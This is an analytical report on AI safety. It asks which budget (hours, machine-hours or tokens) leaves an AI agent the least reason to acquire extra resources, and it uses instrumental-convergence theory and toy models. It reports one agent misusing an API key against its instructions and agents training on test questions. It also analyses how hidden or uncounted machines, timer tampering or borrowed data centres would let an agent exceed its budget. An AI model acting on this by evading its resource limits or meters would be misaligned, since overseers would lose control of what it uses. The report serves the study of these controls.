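# Time limits, compute caps and token caps: which budget gives an AI agent the weakest reason to acquire more resources

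## What a budget is and why an agent might want more than it allows

An AI agent's budget is a limit on how much time, computation or text it may use before its work has to stop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Each agent received the model, a test on which to improve it (such as grade-school arithmetic or programming exercises), internet access, and a computer with one H100, a processor that companies use to train AI. The instructions were to maximize performance, so no score counted as enough. Work stopped when the time ran out, and the agent could run a timer program to see how much remained. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same ten hours and single processor with much newer agents.

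An AI agent of this kind consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools. The scaffold shows the model the current state of the task, the model writes a next step (a command to run, a file to change, a web page to look up), the scaffold carries out the step and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 worked for 104 turns over nine hours and twenty minutes and raised the share of programming exercises that a small model solved from zero to 37%.

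Tokens, elapsed time and total computation are three ways to measure how much an agent has used. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Total computation is usually measured in machine-hours, summed over all the machines.

On a single machine, a time limit also limits computation, since ten hours on one processor is at most ten machine-hours. With more machines, the two can differ. Two machines running for ten hours use twenty machine-hours, and ten machines can use ten machine-hours in one hour. Token use need not track either measure. During a long training run, the agent has almost nothing to read or write, so hours and machine-hours pass while it uses very few tokens. An agent can also use many tokens in little time. Rank and colleagues found that an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max used just under a million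 tokens in an average run of four hours, whereas one on GPT-5.3 Codex used more than ten million in 53 minutes. (They do not say exactly which tokens they counted, so the comparison is rough.) The language model inside the agent normally runs on its provider's computers, so the H100's machine-hours don't include the model's own computation.

A budget can take at least three forms. A time limit restricts elapsed time, however many machines are running. A compute cap restricts total computation. A token cap restricts the amount of text that the language model reads or writes. The ten-hour job has a time limit but no explicit compute cap. The agent had only one processor, an H100, but the written rules include it only as a description of the machine and set no limit on total computation.

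### Why more resources help with almost any goal

Before agents of this sort existed, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is a drive to acquire resources, which is why an agent might want more than its budget allows. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. If it simply picks whatever actions lead to the most wins, some of those actions will get it computing power and money, and nothing in the goal of winning at chess rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks.

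The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more generally as the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims are useful for such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He includes resources among these aims. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and he points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though most people have good reason to do it. Similarly, saying that an agent "wants" more machines need only mean that more machines would serve its task and that it picks its actions by how well they serve that task.

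*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when extra resources are useful to an agent. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, some of which are available only if it holds certain resources. Extra resources can add to the available actions but never remove any, so in the model they never hurt. They have positive value if the best plan the agent could hope for includes a step that it cannot take without them, and no value otherwise. The agent acquires resources by trade rather than force as long as trade serves its goals better.

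The argument has limits, and its proponents mostly acknowledge them. Bostrom grants that an agent without an easy way to obtain resources may find it not worth the effort. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that acquiring resources has to beat the best plan that doesn't involve acquiring them, not just beat doing nothing. For an agent with ten hours, getting a second machine might mean finding a provider, opening an account, paying and copying files across, which takes time the agent could have spent training. The theorems also describe an idealized agent that always finds the best plan. Present agents are far from that, so finding out how they behave requires experiments.

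The most famous illustration is a thought experiment from Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it, Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The example is powerful because the AI's goal is so innocent.

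In a real case that Anthropic described in August 2026, a staff member told an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The first 650 ideas failed. On a second try, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were other instances of Claude working on parts of the problem. It produced 31 million tokens of output over the two sessions and improved a long-standing partial result, but did not prove the hypothesis. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

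Nothing in Anthropic's account of the August attempt suggests that Claude tried to use computers it had not been given. This is weak evidence against Minsky's worry, because Anthropic does not say what limits applied, and an agent that can already run sixty subagents may have little need for other computers.

### Natural endpoints and imposed budgets

Proving the Riemann hypothesis has a natural endpoint, which the ten-hour training job lacks. Once the proof has been checked, the task is done and further work adds nothing. Converting four hundred dates in a spreadsheet from one format to another also has an endpoint. If an agent can finish in ten minutes on one machine, a second machine might let it finish in five, but the spreadsheet would come out the same. Unless someone is rewarding speed, the agent gains nothing from the second machine.

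A natural endpoint helps only if the agent can reach it. Minsky's machine has an endpoint, but until it gets there, a few more supercomputers might make the difference between a proof and no proof. Even an agent that has reached its endpoint may have a use for more resources. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing by acquiring resources and has nothing better to do, it keeps checking and acquiring. Even a small downside to each check would make it stop fairly soon, and for most ordinary tasks the leftover doubt is tiny.

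With an imposed budget, by contrast, someone outside the task sets a limit that ends the work even though more work would still help. The training job shows how much improvement such a limit can prevent. Before any training, the small models averaged 7.5% on the weighted score that Rank and colleagues use. Agents had raised that to around 10–12% after one hour, and the best agent reached 23.2% with ten hours. The versions that the models' own developers had tuned for general use, with far more computation, averaged 51.1%.

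In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, a second machine could have made the agent's first training plan fit its ten-hour budget. The agent tried to train on 203,178 examples. After five hours and 43 minutes, the training was 38% complete and needed nine more hours. Then the command timed out, with just under four hours left in the budget. The full training would have taken nearly fifteen hours on one machine, or a little over seven on two if they could split the work perfectly. Real training doesn't split quite that cleanly, and nobody knows whether using all the examples would have produced a better model. At the rental prices that Rank and colleagues quote, the second machine would have cost at most about $30 for the full ten hours.

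An agent's acquisition incentive is how much better it would score on its task with one more unit of a resource than it was given. This incentive is zero for the spreadsheet but may be large for the training run. It depends on the task and the budget, and an agent may or may not act on it.

An agent's incentive to acquire more also depends on whether the budget binds, meaning that the agent would exceed it if it could. A budget that does not bind creates no incentive. Many of the agents in *PostTrainBench* never came near the ten-hour limit, and those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically quit after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues offered twenty hours, agents often stopped before ten, and the researchers dropped the experiment. These agents were probably stopping too soon, since longer runs tended to score higher among agents with the same scaffold. But an agent that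 has decided it is finished has no use for more hours, even if a more persistent agent could use them. Whether a limit binds therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. With Opus 4.5, scores leveled off after about five hours, while with GPT-5.1 Codex Max they kept rising up to ten.

When an agent has several budgets, often only one of them limits what it can do. An agent with ten hours and a hundred million tokens may run out of time with most of its tokens unused. In that case, a higher token cap would not help it.

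### Three responses to a budget

An agent constrained by its budget can use its allotment better, obtain resources from outside it, or get the limit raised. People easily confuse these because all three let the agent get more done.

Opus 4.5 worked within its limit. After the failed run it cut the training set to 20,000 examples, processed more of them at a time, and finished. With 48 minutes showing on the timer, it started one more run on 30,000. A limit is supposed to produce this kind of good budgeting. Omohundro treats it as a drive toward efficiency, separate from the drive to acquire resources. He argues that a rational system shifts its resources among their uses until the last unit adds as much in one use as in any other. An agent can do all of that with the resources it was given.

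The same experiments contain an example of reaching outside. For some of the tests an AI model at OpenAI grades the answers, so the researchers gave agents a key to OpenAI's paid service, with an explicit instruction to use it for nothing but the evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, an agent on GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it could not use the key to generate training data. Around hour seven, after a string of failed training attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues found one such instance, and they think the restriction had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still take in. Some three hours remained at the time, so it is hard to blame the clock. The case shows that an agent can end up drawing on a resource outside its allotment in the course of ordinary work. It doesn't show that a time limit pushed it there. (Agents in the same experiments also trained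 on the test questions, which is cheating but takes no extra resources.)

An agent might try to raise its limit by asking for more time or tampering with the timer. The instructions in *PostTrainBench* forbade agents from asking the user for feedback, which ruled out the first option.

The kind of budget most affects how much reason an agent has to acquire outside resources, because the value of those resources depends on what the budget counts. Efficient use is welcome under any budget, and a higher limit is worth having whether it is set in hours, machine-hours or tokens.

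An outside machine is a computer, or a model reached over a network, that was not part of the agent's allotment. It adds to the agent's resource footprint, which is all the machines, accounts, money and running processes that the agent uses, whether or not anyone counts them. If the budget's meter does not record what the outside machine does, the agent gets uncounted work, meaning useful work that does not count against the budget. Two things reduce the machine's value to the agent. One is the setup delay, the time between deciding to obtain a resource and getting useful work from it. The other is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that the agent must do one after another. For example, an agent must train a model before testing it, however many machines it has.

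Some people favor a time limit because acquiring resources takes time and extra machines can't shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Others favor a cap on computation or tokens, since an outside machine gains the agent nothing if its work counts against the same total. A third group thinks the choice of unit matters less than whether the budget counts everything the agent uses. Still others hold that no budget removes the drive to acquire resources, because an agent that could do better with more always has some reason to get more, if only by getting the limit raised. Even if they are right, one budget may still be preferable to another because it makes that drive weaker.

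## How much an outside machine is worth under each kind of budget

A small mathematical model can give rough numbers for the disagreement. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published theory. It combines standard results from economics (shadow prices) and parallel computing (Amdahl's law and Brent's bound).

The agent in the model has an open-ended job like the ten-hour training run. Its useful work, w, is measured in units of what one machine working alone does in an hour. Each extra unit raises the score, but by less than the one before, roughly as in the training experiments. Because more work always means a higher score, comparing how much work an outside machine adds under each budget is enough to rank the budgets. In every case the agent starts with one machine and can do ten units with it.

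### Shadow prices

Economists call the value of loosening a constraint a little its shadow price. A bakery whose ovens already run for every hour the law allows would pay for one more hour, and the shadow price is the most that hour could be worth to it. If the ovens stand idle all afternoon, an extra hour is worth nothing. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, shows that a constraint's shadow price is zero whenever the best plan leaves part of it unused. An agent whose best plan leaves part of its budget unused therefore has no incentive to get more of what that budget limits.

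Some AI systems already use such prices. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains one that answers questions by exploring a large network of linked facts. The system has separate budgets, each with its own price, for changes to its working copy of the network, for steps (a stand-in for time) and for the tokens it passes to the model that writes the answer. It adds a link only if the link's estimated usefulness exceeds its price. A single penalty for resource use would not show when the system is short of steps but has tokens to spare.

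A shadow price measures the value of changing the budget itself, such as adding an eleventh hour to a ten-hour deadline. The acquisition incentive measures the value of gaining an outside resource, such as a second machine. An agent with a fixed deadline cannot get the eleventh hour, but a second machine might let it do more in the ten hours it has. How much more depends on how well the job can be split between machines.

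### Sixteen machines for ten hours

Let p be the share of the work that can run in parallel. The rest, 1 − p, has to happen one step after another. On m machines, a unit of work takes (1 − p) + p/m hours, so in T hours the agent gets through

w = T / ((1 − p) + p/m)

With a ten-hour limit and 90% of the work able to run in parallel (p = 0.9), one machine does 10 units, two do 18.2 and sixteen do 64. A seventeenth adds only 1.4. The ceiling is 100 units, because each unit includes a tenth of an hour that extra machines cannot shorten. If only half the work can run in parallel, sixteen machines do 18.8 units and the ceiling is 20. The second machine then adds 3.3 units, a third of the most the agent could gain from outside machines.

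Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) argued that designers should not expect too much from wiring many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed organized data, and this work seemed to be sequential. Even if a special-purpose machine could halve it, the remainder alone would limit any speedup to between five and seven times.

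Real jobs are more complicated than a single share p suggests, but a bound that Brent (1974) proved in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* covers them. Suppose a job contains q machine-hours of work and would take t hours with unlimited machines, so that t is the length of its critical path. Then m machines can finish it in at most t + (q − t)/m hours. To prove this, Brent divides the job into steps within which everything can run at once. A step with more operations than machines takes several rounds, the last of which may leave some machines idle, and adding up the rounds gives the bound. If the critical path is (1 − p)w hours long and the total work is w machine-hours, the bound becomes the formula above.

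The agent may do better than Brent's bound guarantees. If other work can run alongside the critical path, sixteen machines could complete the full 100 units at p = 0.9. One machine would spend all ten hours on the sequential chain, and the other fifteen would have more than enough time for the remaining 90 units. No arrangement can complete more than 100 units, because the critical path would then be longer than ten hours.

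At least one developer has used a limit of this kind to encourage parallel work. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a main agent to hand parts of a task to subagents. The team limited "critical steps", which are the main agent's own steps plus, at each stage, those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step and starts four subagents that take ten steps each, the total is 41 steps but only 11 are critical. The team chose this measure over total steps because it rewards splitting the work well. The resulting system finished some search tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent did.

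The split has to be even, though. If one subagent takes 25 steps and the other three take five each, the total is still 41, but 26 are critical. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also says that more subagents do not help a research agent if one branch is much longer than the rest. The limit on critical steps also seems not to have been enough by itself. The Kimi team added a temporary reward for starting subagents because the main agent tended to fall back on doing everything alone. These subagents were all part of the allotment, so the example is evidence about the incentive to use more workers, but not about whether an agent would go outside the allotment to get them.

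Teams of AI agents also speed up less than Amdahl's law predicts. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks and varied how many tasks depended on others, with p at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. The agents overwrote each other's files, started tasks before the ones they depended on, and spent whole rounds sending messages without finishing anything.

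Better coordination recovers some of this loss. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that teams often ran slower than a single agent, partly because each worker had to rediscover what the coordinator already knew. The system it describes runs a group of tasks in parallel only if the expected time saved exceeds such overheads. On average it finished 2.6 times faster than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So the gain from extra workers depends on the agent's skill as well as on the task. For a training run, the agent could probably use existing software to split the computation without agents having to communicate, so the results for teams may understate what an outside machine is worth there.

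### When the machines arrive late

Suppose the extra machines start work only after a setup delay of s hours, and the agent's own machine keeps working in the meantime. Then

w = s + (T − s) / ((1 − p) + p/m)

With sixteen machines and p = 0.9, each hour of delay removes 5.4 of the 64 units, so a six-minute delay leaves about 63 and a nine-hour delay leaves 15.4. An agent that already has the password to a cloud account faces a delay close to six minutes, while one that first has to earn money or persuade someone to help may face one close to nine hours. The case for short time limits relies partly on this delay.

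The formula overstates the value of outside machines if getting them takes all of the agent's attention, because the agent's own machine then sits idle during the setup. With p = 0.9 and fifteen extra machines, a nine-hour setup leaves time for only 6.4 units, fewer than the ten the agent would have completed on its own machine. Getting all fifteen increases the total if the setup takes less than about 8.4 hours. For one extra machine, the limit is 4.5 hours, or 2.5 hours if p is 0.5.

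But the formula can also overstate how effective delay is, because it assumes that sequential and parallel work are mixed in the same proportion throughout the job. If all the sequential work comes first, the extra machines would have nothing to do at the start. Doing 64 units takes 6.4 hours of sequential work, so in that case a delay of up to 6.4 hours would not reduce the agent's output. Even with a nine-hour delay, the agent could reach 25 units by saving most of its parallel work for the last hour. Most research jobs probably fall between these two cases, since an agent usually runs something, looks at the result and decides what to run next.

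### A cap of ten machine-hours

Under a compute cap of ten machine-hours, w is 10 for any number of counted machines. With p = 0.9, sixteen machines would finish in about 94 minutes instead of ten hours, but the score would be the same.

That assumes the cap counts only the time when machines are busy. Cloud providers usually charge for a rented machine even when it is idle. If the cap also counts idle time, sixteen machines use most of the budget waiting for the sequential steps, and the agent gets only 4 units done. Adding a machine that counts toward the cap then reduces the amount of work the agent can finish.

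An uncounted machine, by contrast, adds one unit for every hour it runs. A compute cap has no deadline, so a single outside machine that runs unnoticed for thirty days adds 720 units, more than seven times the ceiling under the ten-hour limit. Neither p nor s matters much here, because a fully sequential job can still use the whole month and a nine-hour setup takes nine of the 720 hours.

In practice a meter may catch some of the work and miss the rest. Let u be the uncounted share of all the useful work that the agent does. The counted part, (1 − u)w, has to fit within the ten machine-hours, so the most the agent can do is

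w = 10 / (1 − u)

This is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, with u in place of p. If the meter misses half the work, the agent can do 20 units, and if it misses 90%, the agent can do 100. The agent may have to wait a long time for the results, but a compute cap doesn't limit waiting.

The two formulas show where the ranking reverses. With p = 0.9 and sixteen machines available at once, the time limit allows 64 units. The compute cap allows less than that if the meter catches more than only about 16% of the work. If p is 0.5, the time limit allows only 18.8 units, and the meter has to catch more than 53%. If p is 0.9 but the machines take nine hours to arrive, it has to catch about 65%. So the harder it is to use extra machines in time, the more of the work the meter has to catch for a compute cap to leave the weaker incentive.

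### Thinking and jobs under a token cap

A token cap limits how much an agent can think, but starting a training run takes only a line or two of text, whether the run lasts an hour or a month. If the agent's jobs are uncounted and there is no deadline, each machine-hour adds one unit, just as an hour on an uncounted machine does under a compute cap. Again, neither parallelism nor setup delay limits the jobs' value.

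The jobs use some tokens, since the agent has to read the results and choose what to run next. A month of training on a bad plan may be worth no more than a day of it. Returns therefore probably diminish sooner under a token cap than under a compute cap with the same amount of uncounted work, although the model does not include this.

Under a token cap, machine time can be valuable even when an outside machine is not. If the agent can keep its own machine for as long as it likes, it can run a job there for twenty hours instead of finding a second machine and running both for ten. It then has little reason to acquire another machine but a strong reason to keep its existing processes running, and keeping them running also counts as part of its resource footprint. An outside machine becomes valuable when the agent's own machine is too small for the job or someone is going to take it away.

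For tasks that need only thinking, such as working out a proof without any computer search, a token cap works like a compute cap. Splitting the work among subagents adds nothing if their tokens count toward the same total, and it usually wastes some. In the most sequential tasks that Mieczkowski and colleagues set, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and finished 1.13 times as fast. That speedup is a small gain under a time limit, but under a token cap such a team would do only about a sixth of the work that one agent could. However, an outside language model whose tokens aren't counted gives the agent more thinking, and its value is limited only by the task's diminishing returns.

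### Efficiency pays under every budget

Suppose the agent finds a way to do each unit of work with a fifth less computation. Under either the time limit or the compute cap, its own machine then does the equivalent of 12.5 units instead of 10. Under a token cap, an agent that learns to do the same thinking in a fifth fewer tokens gains just as much on a task that needs only thinking.

Omohundro's rule that an agent should divide a resource so that the last unit adds the same amount in each use applies equally to hours, machine-hours and tokens. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a language model with a fixed number of tokens to divide among several problems. The model should keep working on a problem until the next token would add no more than the shadow price, which is the value of one extra token in the budget. It should skip any problem whose tokens would add more elsewhere.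 An agent has the same reason to be thrifty under all three budgets, so that reason doesn't help in choosing between them.

### A time limit and a compute cap together

If the agent has both a ten-hour limit and a cap of ten machine-hours, a counted second machine would only let it finish early. An uncounted one would still help, but only until the deadline. The agent can do no more than the stricter of the two limits allows. If the meter misses half of the work, the compute cap limits the agent to 20 units, even if sixteen machines are available from the start. If the meter misses nearly everything, the deadline limits it to 64 units, or to 15.4 if the machines take nine hours to arrive.

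Both limits need to be tight for this to work. If the agent has ten hours and forty machine-hours but only one machine, it cannot use up its computation in time. It gains from each counted machine it adds until it has six, which can do forty units in ten hours at p = 0.9. A cap this generous gives the agent the same reason to collect machines as a time limit alone, at least up to the sixth.

Adding a deadline to a token cap stops the agent from leaving a job running for a month, but it also makes a second machine worth having, because the agent can no longer make up for a lack of machines by waiting.

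### Where the model could mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that p is constant. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) pointed out that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster, and that mostly the parallel part grows. At Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, three physics programs achieved speedups of more than 1,000 with 1,024 processors.

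An agent with a time limit is in the same position, since extra machines let it do more work by the deadline. If the sequential part takes one hour of the ten no matter how much work the agent does, sixteen machines do 1 + 9 × 16 = 145 units instead of 64, and adding machines always raises the total. This fits an agent that wants to generate as many practice examples as possible. Constant p fits better when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The ceiling of 100 units therefore depends on the kind of task, and a time limit does not guarantee it.

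The model also treats outside machines as free and safe to acquire. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a coordination loss and a penalty for each agent to Amdahl's law, so that beyond some number, adding agents reduces the net benefit. In the ten-hour example, if coordination halves what each machine contributes to the parallel work, sixteen machines do 47 units instead of 64. If there is no coordination loss but the penalty for each machine equals the value of one unit of work, the agent does best with 21 machines when p is 0.9 and with three or four when p is 0.5. The risk that someone notices and ends the run would further reduce the value of acquiring machines. A fixed penalty per machine discourages an agent much less if it has no deadline, because it can spread the penalty over a month of work.

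Finally, the agent in the model always takes the action that raises its score most. Real agents often don't, and the ones that quit the training job early probably didn't.

The table gives the results for p = 0.9 and, where there is a time limit, for up to sixteen machines.

| Budget | What it makes valuable | Most work the agent can do | What changes the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | Machines that can work in parallel and are ready early | 64 units; 15.4 if the machines take nine hours to arrive | A low p or a long s weakens the incentive. A high p with a short s strengthens it. |
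| Ten machine-hours, no deadline | Machines that the meter misses | 10 units if the meter misses nothing; 20 if it misses half the work; no limit if it misses everything | A high uncounted share u can take this from the weakest incentive to the strongest. p and s hardly matter. |
| A token cap, no deadline | Long-running jobs, and outside models whose tokens the meter misses | No limit if jobs are useful and uncounted; 10 units if the task needs only thinking and every token counts | The incentive is strong when jobs do most of the work and weak when thinking does. |
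| Ten hours and ten machine-hours | Machines that the meter misses and that are ready early | 10 units if the meter misses nothing; 20 if it misses half the work; 64 if it misses nearly everything | The incentive is strong only if u and p are both high and s is short. |

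## The view that a time limit leaves the weakest drive

The best argument for a time limit treats acquiring resources as an investment. An agent that wants another machine must first spend attention, and perhaps money, to get it, and the machine does useful work only later. If the deadline arrives before that work makes up for what the agent spent, the agent would have scored better without the machine. A data center, the extreme case, takes years to build, so an agent with ten hours left gains nothing by starting one.

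### How the return depends on the deadline

Suppose an agent can spend each hour either on its task, which yields one unit of work per machine, or on expansion, which adds 5% to its number of machines. Each machine that spends an hour on expansion gives up one unit of work and adds a twentieth of a machine, which can do R/20 units in the R hours left before the deadline. Expansion therefore increases the total work done only if more than 20 hours remain after it.

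A deadline shorter than the payback time removes the reason to expand. With a ten-hour deadline, this agent never expands, and it does ten units of work. With a hundred-hour deadline, it expands to about fifty machines over the first eighty hours, then does about 990 units of work in the last twenty. A deadline ten times as long therefore lets it do about a hundred times as much. The example assumes that the work splits perfectly and that more machines are always available, both of which favor expansion.

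### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model these choices step by step. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent decides when to halt, and only the final state counts, so it loses nothing by gathering resources for a long time first.

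Some regions may not matter to the agent, meaning that nothing that happens there affects its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that needs some resources to carry out but gives back at least as much as it uses, such as making solar panels. If such a plan is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the best overall plans takes resources from that region. If those resources also make possible a better outcome than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes them. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

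In the toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. At each step it can burn one bit per region, which ruins the bit and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about.

The model has no deadline, but adding one makes a large difference. Suppose there are two regions of a thousand bits each. The agent starts with no energy and cares about only one region, which is all 0s. It can use the energy from a burned bit only on the next step. With ten steps, it therefore gains nothing from burning more than nine of the other region's bits, and with one step it gains nothing from burning any. According to a summary of the model in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*,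 an agent takes resources when their usefulness outweighs the cost of extracting them. A deadline reduces the usefulness and leaves the cost unchanged.

### Discounting later rewards

An agent can also be short-sighted without a deadline, if later rewards count for less. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how the best strategy depends on a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as a reward now. A reward ten steps away therefore counts about a thousandth as much if γ is 0.5, and about nine-tenths as much if γ is 0.99.

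Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do on average if someone drew its goal at random. In their main example, the agent can shut itself down for good or enter a room where it can stay in either of two states. Give each state a random reward between 0 and 1. Being shut down then brings an average of 1/2 per step, while an agent in the room can pick the better of two states, which averages 2/3. After the first step, the room is worth 1/6 more per step, and with discounting the total advantage is

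γ / (6(1 − γ))

This comes to about 0.02 if γ is 0.1, 0.17 if γ is 0.5, and 16.5 if γ is 0.99. With a deadline n steps later and no discounting, the advantage would be n/6. So having options is worth less when fewer later steps count, whether because of discounting or a deadline.

At γ = 0 the agent is greedy, meaning it goes to whichever next state has the highest reward and ignores what it could do from there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the best strategies are also greedy when γ is close to 0.

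Turner and colleagues prove that, at every value of γ, if one branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, at least as many goals favor the larger branch as the smaller. The theorems therefore don't show that power-seeking fades steadily as discounting gets heavier. But environments rarely have this exact symmetry. A result that covers more ordinary environments applies at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, and Turner and colleagues extend only part of it to values just below 1. Both results are about keeping options open. It is a conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources when γ is close to 1.

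### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that people read too much into both models. He disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That claim is much stronger than saying an agent will rent a processor, but some of his objections are also relevant here.

An agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Thorstad points out that he has plenty of uses for money but still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. It would then move resources into that region rather than out of it.

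Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Turner and colleagues show that reshuffling the rewards of a goal that favors shutdown usually gives a goal that doesn't, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Perhaps a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would avoid shutdown either. Or perhaps it really would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

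If Thorstad is right, the theorems can't establish that a far-sighted agent will try to acquire more machines, so they can't establish that a deadline would stop it. The investment argument still holds because it claims only that a deadline reduces the incentive to acquire resources that take time to yield a net benefit, whether or not the agent acts on that incentive.

### An agent in a sealed room

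In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that would have no use for power in the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. BoMAI learns to get as much reward as possible in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

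While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. The operator can press a button to get out, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. Suppose the agent persuades the operator to rent it a thousand computers. The operator has to leave the room to do so, and by then the agent has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so the computers can't increase it. The agent may still have reason to influence things inside the room, including the operator, but it has no reason to seek influence outside.

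The agent also has to learn this. Cohen and colleagues worry that it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving and then starting a process that changes the number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does.

Their solution is to make the agent favor explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. Keeping track of the outside world should take extra memory, so the agent should come to treat that world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, if this assumption is right, a large enough memory penalty makes it as likely as one wants that the agent eventually sees no use in affecting the outside world. The evidence for the assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic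 Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) found that successful agents in ten simulated environments tended to use larger networks in larger environments. No one could run BoMAI as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

The time limit does very little to reduce the agent's reason to acquire resources in this design. Cohen and colleagues include it only so that each episode doesn't last forever. The seal is what keeps the agent from using rented computers. Without it, an agent with ten hours could rent computers in the first hour and use them for the other nine. The restriction to one episode's reward also matters, because an agent that cared about later episodes could get the departing operator to arrange help for those episodes, however short each one was.

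BoMAI's episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent can write only a limited amount of text at each, so its budget is closer to a token cap than to a limit on hours. The design supports the idea that an agent has no reason to acquire outside resources if it can't use them before it stops caring, but it doesn't particularly support measuring the budget in hours.

### What a clock is good for

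A time limit does have practical advantages over a compute cap. Elapsed time is easy to measure and is the same however many machines the agent has found, whereas enforcing a compute cap requires someone to know about every machine.

An agent with money can buy processors, tokens and help from other models, but it can't buy more time before a deadline. Even an agent with a hundred hidden machines can benefit from them only until the deadline. To enforce the limit, whoever runs the job has to keep the clock where the agent can't alter it and collect the work when the time is up. Both are much easier than finding hidden machines.

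### Renting instead of building

The investment argument works only if setup takes a long time relative to the limit. Building a data center does, but an agent with a cloud account can rent a machine in minutes, and losing a few minutes of a ten-hour limit hardly makes the machine less useful.

A short deadline also changes which resources are worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square meter of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around a hundred million joules in plants and other biomass. An agent with a year could get far more energy by collecting the sunlight, but an agent with only a day would do better to burn the biomass. The computing equivalent of biomass is a machine that someone else has already built and switched on. An agent with a short deadline may therefore have a strong reason to use someone else's data center,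 though it has no reason to build one.

Faster agents weaken the argument further. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's planning horizon in steps rather than hours, and a faster agent fits more steps into the same ten hours. It still has to wait for a human to approve an account, but it finishes its own parts of the setup sooner, such as comparing providers and writing the configuration.

### Caring about what happens after the deadline

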